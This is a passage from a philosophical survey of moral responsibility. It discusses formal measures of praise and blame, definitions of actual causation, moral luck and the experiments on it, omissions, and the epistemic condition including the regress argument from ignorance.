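| 0.5 | 80 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.18 | 0.28 |

The mistake does not affect the measure of blameworthiness, which has a separate formula.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add one more refinement. If an action with a lower cost would have been at least as effective, they use that cost instead. Suppose the swimmer could have thrown a lifebelt, which would have worked just as well at a cost of 2. Her degree of praiseworthiness on the corrected formula drops from 0.6 to 0.51. They have in mind people who go to great trouble mainly for some other purpose, such as a swimmer who wants to impress the crowd on the beach. But the refinement also reduces the praise for a swimmer who was just as brave but too alarmed to think of the lifebelt. They hope to find out by experiment how people assign praise in such cases.

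### Does praise require less freedom than blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use different formulas for praise and blame, but both formulas compare what the agent did with something else the agent could have done. Some philosophers doubt that praise requires that the agent could have done something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin criticize the common assumption that praise and blame require the same capacities.

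Wolf (1980) argued in *Asymmetrical freedom* that people can be responsible for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they could not have done otherwise, but are responsible for doing the wrong thing only if they could have done otherwise. This is known as the asymmetry thesis.

Wolf developed the idea in *Freedom within Reason*, which Fischer and Ravizza (1992) summarise and criticise in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*. She holds that the freedom we need for responsibility is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. A person who does this is using the ability, so she obviously has it, and she doesn't also need the ability to do wrong. Wolf asks why anyone would want the power to act against every good reason. But a person who does wrong is not using the ability to do right, so to hold him responsible we need to know that he had it and could have acted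 differently.

People who run into burning houses to save children often say afterwards that they couldn't have just stood there. If this is literally true of a rescuer, we don't usually think she deserves less praise. But if a man sets fire to a house because of a compulsion he literally could not have resisted, we blame him much less, or not at all.

Wolf's thesis is a problem for Beckers's plan to settle responsibility first and consider later whether the outcome was good or bad. If Wolf is right, we can't know whether an agent needed an alternative to be responsible until we know whether they acted rightly. Responsibility can still come before praise and blame, because Wolf requires the same ability for both, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. But we can't describe this ability without saying something about what is right, and Beckers's causal models contain no such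 information.

It also causes a problem for the praise formula. If the woman could not have stood outside, running in was her only option. She then has no other default to compare it with, so δ is 0, there is no extra cost, and she gets no praise. We can give her a higher degree only by modeling standing outside as if she could have done it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem by assuming that agents always have a choice.

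Fischer and Ravizza argue that a fuller range of examples shows the asymmetry thesis to be false. In one well-known kind of example, due to Harry Frankfurt, a man does wrong for his own reasons, while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he hesitates. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems to deserve blame. If he does, blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, and so it doesn't differ from praise in the way Wolf claims.

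One could also object to the thesis by arguing that praise does require an alternative. Suppose the woman would have run into any burning house, whether or not there was a child inside. We would then hesitate to praise her for saving the child, because she wasn't responding to the child's danger. So perhaps she deserves praise only if she could have acted differently. But the example supports only the requirement that she would have stayed outside if there had been no child. She could meet that requirement even if she was unable to stay outside when there was one, so Wolf can accept it.

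Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a restricted version of the thesis. Moral norms help determine which actions are right, but they also guide deliberation and can forbid us even to treat some actions as options. The woman who never considered leaving the child to burn was following such a norm. It would be odd to give her less credit because she took the norm so seriously that she couldn't have acted otherwise. Mayr concludes that responsibility for praiseworthy actions does not always require an alternative.

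Wolf's claim that praise doesn't always require the ability to do otherwise seems right, and Frankfurt's example doesn't count against it, since that example is about blame. But if Frankfurt's example also works, then blame doesn't always require that ability either, and there is no asymmetry between praise and blame in this respect.

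## Must the agent have caused the outcome?

Since the degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on what happens after the act, we can't use it to determine who is responsible for a death. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same victim. Each assassin is blameworthy to the same degree whether his bullet kills the victim, the other bullet gets there first, or both bullets miss because the victim bends down to tie a shoelace. In the last case, there is no death for anyone to be responsible for.

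It seems that an agent must also be an actual cause of an outcome to be responsible for it, meaning that the agent's act brought the outcome about in the case as it happened. The obvious test is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. By this test, diverting the trolley caused the one man's death, since he would have lived if the agent had left the lever alone.

The test fails in an example that Beckers takes from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Both assassins shoot, and their bullets pierce the victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if the first and second assassin shoot, and let V be 1 if the victim dies:

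V = A₁ or A₂

If we set A₁ to 0, A₂ is still 1 and the victim still dies, so the first assassin's shot fails the test. The second assassin's shot fails for the same reason, so according to the test neither assassin caused the death, even though the victim has two fatal wounds.

### Three definitions of an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition holds part of what happened fixed. In one of their standard examples, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would have shattered anyway. But if we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and suppose that Suzy doesn't either, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

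As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the definition, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X and φ both happened.
2. If we changed X while holding some other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, φ would not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant facts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

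When the two bullets strike together, changing one shot isn't enough to save the victim, whatever we hold fixed, but changing both is. The cause is therefore the pair of shots, and each shot is part of that cause. Halpern suggests treating a part of a cause as a cause, in which case each assassin caused the death.

Braham and van Hees use a different definition, from the legal scholar Richard Wright. An event is a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS). The set is sufficient if it contains only things that actually happened and guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. The event is necessary if the set no longer guarantees the outcome without it. The first assassin's shot guarantees the death by itself, so it is a sufficient set of one. Removing it leaves an empty set, which doesn't guarantee the death, so the shot is a cause. The same reasoning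 makes the second assassin's shot a cause.

Beckers's own definition, the counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS), adds a comparison with what the agent could have done instead. It gives the same answer as NESS for the simultaneous bullets, so that case doesn't show why he adds the comparison.

### When one bullet arrives first

Suppose the first assassin is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and the second bullet passes overhead. Philosophers call this late preemption. Only the first assassin killed the victim, but the simple test again implies that neither did, because the victim would still have died if either one had held fire.

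To represent the difference in timing, we need variables for whether each bullet hits. H₁ is 1 if the first bullet hits, and H₂ is 1 if the second one does:

H₁ = A₁

H₂ = A₂ and not H₁

V = H₁ or H₂

Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second bullet missed (H₂ = 0). With that fact fixed, the victim would have lived if the first assassin had not shot, so the first shot is a cause. Holding other facts fixed does not make the second shot a cause, because the first bullet kills the victim whether or not the second assassin shoots.

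NESS gives the same answer if we apply it one step at a time. The first shot caused the first hit, and the first hit caused the death. A chain from the second shot to the death would have to go through the second hit, which never happened. But Braham and van Hees work with games in which the outcome depends directly on the agents' strategies, so their model leaves out the hits. With only the two shots and the death in the model, we can't distinguish this case from the one in which the bullets strike together, and both assassins count as causes.

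Applying NESS step by step creates a new problem. Suppose the first assassin holds fire and the second kills the victim. Because the first assassin holds fire, his bullet does not hit, so the second assassin's bullet does, and that hit kills the victim. Each step satisfies NESS, so the step-by-step test implies that the first assassin caused the death by not shooting, which is absurd.

CNESS avoids this. An event is a CNESS cause of an outcome if it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some chain of variables, and some alternative to the event would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along that chain or any part of it. Holding fire leads to the death along the chain A₁, H₁, H₂, V. Shooting would have led to it along A₁, H₁, V, which is part of the same chain, so holding fire is not a CNESS cause.

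When the first assassin does shoot, his shot leads to the death along A₁, H₁, V. Holding fire would have led to the death only through H₂, which isn't in that chain. His shot is therefore a cause, as it should be.

Under all three definitions, once we include the hits, the second assassin in the late preemption case did not cause the death. Beckers concludes that he isn't responsible for the death, although his act is still blameworthy. He tried to kill someone, and the other assassin being faster doesn't excuse that.

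### The man who loaded the gun

Beckers also argues that Halpern and Pearl's definition is wrong, using a version of their own example that he calls Loader. A prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl say that A's loading is not a cause of the death, since nobody fired the gun he loaded, and their definition gives that result.

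Beckers adds the condition that C shoots only if B doesn't. B still doesn't fire the gun A loaded, so A's loading should still not count as a cause. But if A doesn't load the gun and B shoots, B's gun is empty, C doesn't fire, and the prisoner lives. Changing only one of these facts would not save him. So A's loading and B's not shooting together count as a cause, which makes A's loading part of a cause.

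Halpern could deny that a part of a cause is a cause, but he would then get the wrong answer about the bullets that strike together, because each shot is also only part of a cause.

A second objection, from Rosenberg and Glymour, concerns a gang leader who orders his followers to join him in a murder. They obey, and all of them shoot the victim at the same time. If the followers shoot if and only if the leader does, changing the leader's action is enough to save the victim, so he is a cause by himself and condition 3 excludes the followers. Rosenberg and Glymour call this a "morally intolerable result".

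| Event | Is it a cause, intuitively? | Simple test | Halpern and Pearl | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either shot, when the bullets strike together | Yes | No | Yes, as part | Yes | Yes |
| The first shot, when it arrives first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The second shot, when it arrives too late | No | No | No | No | No |
| The first assassin's holding fire | No | No | No | Yes | No |
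| A's loading, if C shoots only when B doesn't | No | No | Yes, as part | No | No |
| A gang follower's shot | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

CNESS gives the intuitive answer in all these cases, but Beckers chose them to support it. Describing the cases in more detail also answers both objections to Halpern and Pearl. The gang model uses one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. If we separate them, each follower's shot becomes part of a cause, as in the case of the two assassins. In the Loader case, we can add a variable for whether B's loaded gun goes off. If we hold fixed that it didn't, the prisoner would have lived if B had pulled the trigger. B's not shooting is then a cause by itself, and A's loading is no longer part of a cause.

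This isn't a complete defence of Halpern and Pearl, since their definition doesn't require us to add these variables. But CNESS is also sensitive to such choices. In Beckers's version of the Loader case, B's not shooting is not a CNESS cause of the death, but it becomes one if we add the variable for whether B's loaded gun goes off. With either definition, whoever builds the model has to decide which steps matter.

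Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that another definition of causation based on counterfactuals could replace theirs without affecting their definitions of blameworthiness and intention.

### Moral luck

The slower assassin failed to kill anyone only because his colleague was faster. If he is responsible for less than his colleague, what people are responsible for depends partly on luck. This conflicts with the plausible principle that we are responsible only for what we control.

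Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". In one of Nagel's cases, someone carelessly leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. The person is equally careless whether or not the baby drowns, but has done something awful only if it does.

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander who saw the accident, and Williams calls this special feeling agent-regret. In another case, a painter modelled on Gauguin abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams thinks only success could justify the painter's choice, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed.

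Michael Zimmerman replies that luck affects what people are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. Suppose two people each shoot at an enemy, and a passing bird stops one of the bullets. The person whose bullet gets through is responsible for a death, so he is responsible for more things than the other. But he isn't more blameworthy, because neither of them had any control over the bird.

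This seems right about the two assassins. It also explains why someone can remain equally blameworthy while their responsibility for the outcome changes. We need the causal facts to know what someone should be sorry for, and the facts about their choice to know how much blame they deserve.

Zimmerman's view is less attractive when he extends it to luck in circumstances. Nagel imagines someone who would have collaborated with the Nazis had he stayed in Germany, but who left for business reasons before they came to power. If luck never affects how blameworthy people are, the emigrant is as blameworthy as a collaborator, even though he did nothing we could blame him for. Zimmerman accepts this conclusion. We can reject it and still accept his reply about results, because the two assassins made the same choice, while the emigrant never made the collaborator's choice.

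Some people will still feel that a killer deserves more blame than someone who tried to kill and failed. Nagel's puzzle depends on that reaction being widespread, and psychologists have tested whether it is.

### What do people blame and punish?

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk and lose control on icy roads. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts, while the other kills a girl and faces 2.5 to 15 years in prison. Most of us think they behaved equally wrongly but wouldn't be happy to give them the same punishment.

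To find out which facts affect such judgments, Cushman wrote short stories that varied three things independently. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class. She either does or doesn't believe the heat will burn her partner's hand, she either does or doesn't want to burn it, and the metal either burns the hand or doesn't. Each participant read eight stories with different settings and answered one type of question on a seven-point scale. A group of 160 participants answered each type. The table gives the share of the variation in their average answers that each factor explained.

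| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment does the agent deserve? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness depended almost entirely on what was in Jenny's mind. Blame and punishment depended both on that and on whether she hurt anyone.

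In a third experiment, the harm always happened, but the agent didn't always cause it. For example, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal in time and then picks up another hot piece. Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. When someone tried to cause harm and failed, people were also more lenient if the victim suffered the harm in another way than if the victim was fine.

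Cushman tested this odd result, which he calls "blame blocking", in a fourth experiment. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version, the rival is unharmed. In the other, he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. Of the 200 people who read each version, 19.5% gave the runner no prison time when the rival lived, and 34.5% gave him none when the rival died. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Among people who did assign a sentence, its length didn't differ significantly between the versions.

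Cushman's explanation is that we judge in two separate ways. We can start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, or start from an act and examine the agent's state of mind. When the rival dies, the first way leads us to the hazelnuts, and this sometimes stops us from considering the attempted murder.

Prochownik and Cushman (2019), in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*, repeated the poppy seed experiment with 840 people and a plan registered in advance. They got almost the same result, with 18% assigning no punishment when the rival lived and 35% when he died. They also asked those who had read about the death what they thought the punishment was for. When they excluded people who had thought only of the death, for which the poisoner wasn't responsible, the 35% fell to 28%, still above the 18% for the rival who lived. They concluded that misunderstanding the question couldn't explain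 the whole effect.

But more than half of the people who read about the death had thought only of the poppy seeds, and 22% of them assigned no punishment, which wasn't significantly different from 18%. So the blame blocking effect is easy to reproduce, but it may come mainly from people who were thinking at least partly about a death that the poisoner didn't cause.

*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) raises a more serious objection to Cushman's claim about blame. Cushman's stories don't say how careful Jenny was, so when the metal burns her partner's hand, readers may assume that she should have asked the teacher about the danger or told her partner to wear gloves. They would then be blaming her for carelessness, not bad luck. In the paper's own experiments, people read about a man who confronts a suspected intruder.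 Outcomes affected blame mainly by making the man seem more negligent, but in the experiment with the larger contrast between outcomes, outcomes also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), used a story much like Nagel's. A mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. People who read only one version judged the mother more harshly if her son drowned. But the vast majority of people who could compare the two mothers considered them equally blameworthy and their behaviour equally wrong. The outcome affected judgments about punishment more than the other judgments, which suggests that Cushman was wrong to group blame with punishment.

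A recent review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, still groups blame and punishment as judgments that depend on outcomes as well as mental states. But it accepts that perceived negligence may explain much of the effect of outcomes, and that the evidence for a direct effect is strongest for punishment.

On balance, these results favour Zimmerman. When people consider both cases together, most don't believe that bad luck makes someone more blameworthy. They may still want a harsher punishment for the person who caused the harm, but that is a separate judgment, and perhaps one they should reconsider.

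### Can an omission be a cause?

In causal models, doing nothing is a value of the action variable like any other, so it can be a cause. On all three definitions, leaving the trolley's lever alone is a cause of the five deaths, and Bob caused Tom's death by doing nothing.

An omission can seem important to the agent without being a cause of the outcome. Beckers imagines that the first assassin holds fire while wrongly believing that his gun is a flare gun, which he could have used to warn the victim. Since the gun was an ordinary one, firing it would have killed the victim, and holding fire did not cause the death. If it had been a flare gun and the victim would have ducked, holding fire would have been a cause. He is in much the same position as the assassin whose bullet arrived too late. We can blame him for his choice, but not for causing the death.

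The definitions count too many omissions as causes. In a familiar example, a plant dies because a neighbour who promised to water it forgot. The plant would also have lived if the King had watered it. If we include a variable for whether he did, his failure to water it is as much a cause of its death as the neighbour's failure is.

Some philosophers, including Michael Moore, deny that omissions are ever causes. Moore thinks we can be responsible for an omission because the outcome would not have happened if we had acted, and he distinguishes this kind of dependence from causation. On this view, we would have to widen the causal condition on responsibility to include harms that an agent could have prevented.

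We could instead say that an omission is a cause only if the agent should have acted, so that the neighbour caused the plant's death and the King didn't. This may be close to how people think, since the experiments in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) suggest that moral judgments can influence causal ones. Causal judgments also influence moral ones, as Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acts and omissions affects moral judgments mainly through judgments about causation. But if we had to know what someone should have done before we could say what they caused, causation would no longer be a morally neutral component of responsibility.

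It is simpler to accept that the King's omission is a cause and to say that he isn't responsible because he had never heard of the plant. A stranger next door who knew that it was dying and could easily have watered it would be responsible to some extent for its death, but unlike the neighbour who made the promise, she could reply that nobody had asked her to look after it.

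## What must the agent have known or foreseen?

The King would have had to know about the plant to be responsible for its death. Philosophers call this kind of requirement the epistemic condition, which covers whatever an agent must know, believe or be able to foresee to be responsible. For a long time, most philosophers thought it raised few difficulties compared with free will. In the late 1990s, Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen began to argue that people who do wrong may rarely meet it.

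The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on the wall of the fitness centre where he works. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John may have thought the button was a light switch, in which case he didn't know what he was doing. He may have meant to start the treadmill but not foreseen that Mary would get hurt. He may have foreseen it and seen nothing wrong with hurting her. Or he may have believed he had no alternative to pressing the button.

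Nearly everyone agrees that the light-switch mistake excuses John, unless the mistake was his own fault. The other kinds of ignorance are more controversial. Zimmerman thinks John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough if he believed someone might get hurt. The second view seems better. Someone who pushes a stranger down the stairs and foresees only bruises is still to blame if the stranger breaks a wrist.

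On moral significance, some philosophers hold that John must have believed he was acting wrongly. Others hold that he only needed to be aware of what made the act wrong, such as the harm to Mary. As for alternatives, Neil Levy thinks we can blame people only if they believed they could do something else. Carolina Sartorio disagrees. She uses a variation on Frankfurt's example in which the wrongdoer finds out that someone stands ready to make him act. If he ignores this and acts for the reasons he already had, he still seems blameworthy.

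John doesn't need knowledge in the strict sense. Rosen describes a man called Dorfman who puts what he takes to be arsenic in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. But the chemist who sold it to him was notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman's belief was too poorly supported to count as knowledge. It would be ridiculous to blame him less for that, because blame depends on what he believed.

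### When is ignorance an excuse?

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker called Ed who strays onto private land without realising it. If the boundary was well marked and Ed carelessly missed the signs, he is blameworthy for his ignorance and therefore for trespassing. If he watched out for signs but still missed them, he is blameworthy for neither.

Ed could have found out who owned the land by checking the records at the municipal office before he set out. But nobody expects people to do this before a walk. So someone's ignorance is not their fault merely because they could have known better. They must also have failed to do something that morality requires of people in their position.

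Holly Smith (1983) called an earlier failure of this kind a benighting act, and distinguished three views about whether the resulting ignorance excuses the later wrong. On the conservative view, blameworthy ignorance is no excuse. On the moderate view it is a partial excuse, and on the liberal view it is a full excuse, so the person is to blame only for the benighting act.

Zimmerman's reply to the problem of moral luck gives some support to the liberal view. If two walkers ignore the signs and only one happens to cross a boundary, they have been equally careless, and the other's luck doesn't make him less blameworthy. But on all three views, there is something to blame a person for only if the benighting act was itself blameworthy. Zimmerman and Rosen's argument starts from this claim.

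### The regress argument

Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, illustrates the argument with one of Rosen's examples. A surgeon orders type B blood for a patient with type A. She is mistaken about the blood type because she didn't double-check the patient's chart just before the operation, as standard practice requires, and someone had recently updated it. Most people would say that she is blameworthy for harming her patient. Zimmerman and Rosen think we have no right to say so yet, for the following reasons:

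1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if they are blameworthy for their ignorance.
2. Nobody can directly choose what to believe, so a person is blameworthy for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which they are blameworthy.
3. The earlier act or omission has to meet the same standard as any other. The person must have known that it was wrong, or have been blameworthy for not knowing.
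4. All this applies to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts.

By premise 1, the surgeon is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for not knowing the blood type. By premise 2, this depends on whether she is blameworthy for not checking the chart. She is if she decided to skip the check although she knew it was wrong. But she probably just didn't think of it. In that case, premise 3 takes us back to premise 1, and we have to look for something she did earlier, such as failing to ask a colleague to remind her although she knew she was forgetful. If she didn't think of that either, we have to go back further.

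The search can succeed only if it finds something the surgeon did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call this akrasia. Rosen writes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

Zimmerman and Levy think that akratic benighting acts are rare, while Rosen argues that we can hardly ever tell whether one occurred. Someone who starts out believing that he ought to stay late and check the charts may persuade himself by six o'clock that going home is just as reasonable. He then goes home without acting against his judgment, but to an observer he looks the same as someone who goes home still believing he ought to stay. If Rosen is right, we are rarely justified in blaming anyone.

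William FitzPatrick notes in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that the skeptical argument from ignorance is less ambitious than the traditional argument from determinism, because it allows that people can in principle be responsible for what they do. It also requires no theory about the laws of nature, so we can't dismiss it by pointing out that determinism may be false.

Premise 4 extends the argument to people who know all the relevant facts. Rosen describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. He thinks only a moral genius could have recognised that the practice was wrong, so we shouldn't blame the lord for taking part. He takes the same view of an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. The father treated his daughters unfairly and ought to apologise when he realises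 it, but on Rosen's view he isn't blameworthy, and his daughters are morally obliged to forgive him.

### How conscious must the belief be?

The mildest response is to accept most of the argument but require less than a conscious belief that the act is wrong. We know many things that we aren't thinking about. In Ishtiyaque Haji's example, Tara drinks a third gin and tonic without it occurring to her that she shouldn't, although she would admit this if asked. She seems blameworthy. If she weren't, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

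A belief with weaker content may also be enough. Alexander Guerrero argues that people are blameworthy for killing an organism if they know that they don't know whether it has significant moral status, unless they believe that something of great moral importance compels them to kill it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports Philip Robichaud's example of a driver who doesn't think he has a duty to check his brake lights but does think it would be good to. Robichaud holds that if the lights fail and someone dies, the driver can be blameworthy for the death.

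Levy objects that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a belief they aren't thinking about. But we often act for good reasons without reasoning explicitly. Someone may decide to take a break in the park partly because she knows her friends are often there, even if she isn't thinking about them.

These weaker requirements make it much easier to blame the surgeon. She surely knew that skipping checks is dangerous, and if she had any inkling of this when she went into the operating theatre, the regress stops there. But the weaker requirements don't make it easier to blame someone who sincerely sees nothing wrong in what he does, or someone who completely forgets. The two best-known replies to the argument each address one of these cases.

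### Does blame depend on poor regard for others?

Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman hold that what makes someone blameworthy is a lack of proper concern for other people's interests. A slaveholder who beats a slave lacks this concern, whatever she believes about the morality of slavery. She is therefore directly blameworthy for the beating, however she came by her beliefs. This view contradicts premise 1 in cases of moral ignorance. Ignorance of facts can still excuse, because a man who thinks he is turning on a light shows no disregard for the woman on the treadmill.

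Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim, a runaway slave, to escape, although he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner and therefore wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even if he couldn't say so. Paulina Sliwa replies that Huck doesn't do the right thing intentionally, because he doesn't know that it is right. Zimmerman goes further and says Huck is blameworthy, since he did what he thought was wrong. If Zimmerman's theory implies this, that is a good reason to doubt the theory.

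The usual objection to Arpaly and Harman is that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to know better. Matthew Talbert answers that it isn't unfair to resent someone who knowingly and deliberately hurt us. Levy objects that this confuses being bad with being blameworthy. An example from Holly Smith supports Levy. Clara has always disliked Bonnie but has kept her nasty remarks to herself, partly to protect her own reputation. A hypnotist removes her concern for her reputation, and she harshly insults Bonnie's appearance. The insults express real ill will, but Smith thinks that Clara isn't blameworthy for them, because the hypnotist has disabled the motives that usually restrain her.

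So poor regard is not enough for blameworthiness, but it helps us see what is wrong with premise 4. Rosen also supposes, for the sake of argument, that President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima but believed it was right after scrupulously reviewing the moral considerations on both sides. Rosen thinks that blameless moral ignorance excuses both Truman and the Sumerian lord. But Truman, in this example, thought seriously about everyone's interests and made a mistake about a hard question, while the lord thought that some people's interests hardly counted. Unlike the lord's mistake, Truman's is compatible with full concern for the victims, just as a mistake about a light switch is.

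We should still blame the lord less than someone who keeps slaves today. People took a long time to work out what was wrong with slavery, and those who lived before the arguments existed had much less chance of changing their minds. But his ignorance only reduces the blame; it doesn't remove it. The same seems true of the father in 1952, who knew how much a college education was worth and gave it only to his sons.

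### Could and should they have known?

George Sher's best-known example is about forgetting. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a very hot day and leaves the family dog in the van, as she usually does, because picking up the children never takes long. This time, a complicated dispute about a punishment takes several hours to sort out. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious from the heat.

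Most people think Alessandra is to blame. But she loves the dog, so the lapse doesn't show poor regard for it. It also wasn't wrong to leave the dog in the van for a few minutes, and she couldn't have predicted the dispute. Sher concludes that people can be blameworthy for what they do in complete ignorance, as long as they could and should have known better.

Rudy, who also publishes as Fernando Rudy-Hiller, spells this out. Alessandra must have the capacity to remember the dog, nothing must seriously interfere with her use of it, and we must be able to demand that she remember. Rudy accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2. He argues that Zimmerman and Rosen find it obvious that we don't directly control our ignorance only because they assume that control requires acting intentionally and with full awareness. On his conception, a person directly controls whether she remembers if she has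 the relevant capacities and a fair chance to use them. Rudy concedes that he can't refute the narrower conception. He offers his own to those who want to keep at least some of our ordinary judgments about blame.

Levy replies that remembering is something that happens to us. If Alessandra needed the thought of the dog to occur to her, then expecting her to remember is expecting her to be lucky. It is also hard to say when someone has a capacity she didn't use. Sher thinks Alessandra had the capacity to remember if she would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations. The answer then depends on which situations count, because she would have remembered on ordinary afternoons at the school, but perhaps almost never on afternoons with a crisis that lasts for hours.

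Rudy-Hiller narrowed his view in 2019. He now thinks that, to be blameworthy, people must also have been aware of the risk that they would forget and have known how to guard against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the revised view with the example of Frank, who learns halfway through cooking that guests with a gluten-free diet are coming. He changes his plans, gets caught up in being a good host, and forgets to turn off the stove, which causes a fire. He has never been in this situation before and has no particular reason to distrust his memory, so he is blameless on the revised view. Alessandra is probably blameless on this view too.

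The table shows how the three approaches judge some of these people.

| Person | Regress argument | Poor regard for others | Could and should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon, if she never thought of the chart | Not blameworthy, unless an earlier knowing wrong explains it | Blameworthy only if the lapse shows she cared too little | Blameworthy |
| The Sumerian lord | Not blameworthy | Blameworthy | Not blameworthy, if he had no fair chance to know better |
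| Alessandra | Not blameworthy | Not blameworthy | Blameworthy for Sher, probably not on Rudy-Hiller's revised view |

Many philosophers treat our reactions to such cases as evidence, but they may be unreliable. Levy and Talbert suggest that when we see a bad result, we wrongly assume that the person didn't care enough. This fits Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin's finding that bad outcomes make people seem more negligent. However, Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people's judgments about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person seemed to care.

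Sher's approach works best for the surgeon. Her profession requires surgeons to check charts because they forget things, and she could easily have followed that rule. Alessandra had no such rule, and we might judge her less harshly if the dog had been fine. Nobody has found a single requirement that gives convincing results for all these people, and there may not be one. Zimmerman later restricted his argument to one form of blameworthiness, the kind that is supposed to justify punishment, which makes his conclusion much easier to believe.

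### Whose probabilities should we use?

In the formal theories, the epistemic condition becomes a question of which probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples in which the agent's own probabilities would be a bad choice. A man drinks several bottles of beer, drives off and runs over a pedestrian, although he had thought an accident was unlikely. A doctor prescribes a drug, honestly believing it has no harmful side effects, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The literature sent to the doctor specifically warned about such patients, but he was too lazy to read it.

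They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the literature, but their definition lets us choose which probabilities to use.

The value of δ can depend heavily on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the drug kills patients with this heart condition with probability 0.2, while an equally effective drug has a risk of only 0.01. The doctor thinks both risks are 0.01. Using his probabilities, prescribing the first drug makes no difference to the patient's chance of dying, so δ is 0. Using the probabilities in the literature, δ is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19.

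Using the second set of probabilities means blaming the doctor for what he could and should have known. Zimmerman and Rosen would look instead at his decision not to read the literature, and use what he believed at that point. Suppose he thought there was a 0.1 chance that it contained a warning like this one. By his own estimate, prescribing the drug without reading had a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. Reading first, and changing the drug if necessary, had a risk of 0.01. So δ is 0.019, a tenth of the previous figure. If he was certain that the literature contained nothing new, δ is 0, and we would have to look for an even earlier decision.

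So we have to take a side in the dispute about ignorance before we can use the formula. If we use the probabilities that the agent should have had, Ed's walk suggests that these are the ones he would have had after taking the precautions we can demand of a walker. Ed didn't have to visit the municipal office, so they needn't be the most accurate probabilities anyone could have obtained. The doctor has to read the warnings he receives, but he doesn't have to run his own clinical trial. For the drunk driver, we can use the probabilities he would have had when he was sober.

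If we replace the agent's own probabilities, we lose one attraction of the degree of blameworthiness, which was that agents can calculate it before they act. The doctor hasn't read the warning, so he can't arrive at 0.19 when he picks up his pen. At most, he can work out that the warning might be worth reading. So we may need one number for judging people and another for advising them.

Daniel Miller raises a related problem for philosophers who hold people responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen but didn't. Some of these philosophers also hold that blameless ignorance excuses. Miller points out that the two claims conflict when a person is blameless for failing to foresee something foreseeable. These philosophers could avoid the conflict by holding people responsible for unforeseen consequences only when they are to blame for not foreseeing them. But then they need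 to explain when someone is to blame for failing to foresee something, which is the question that started the regress.

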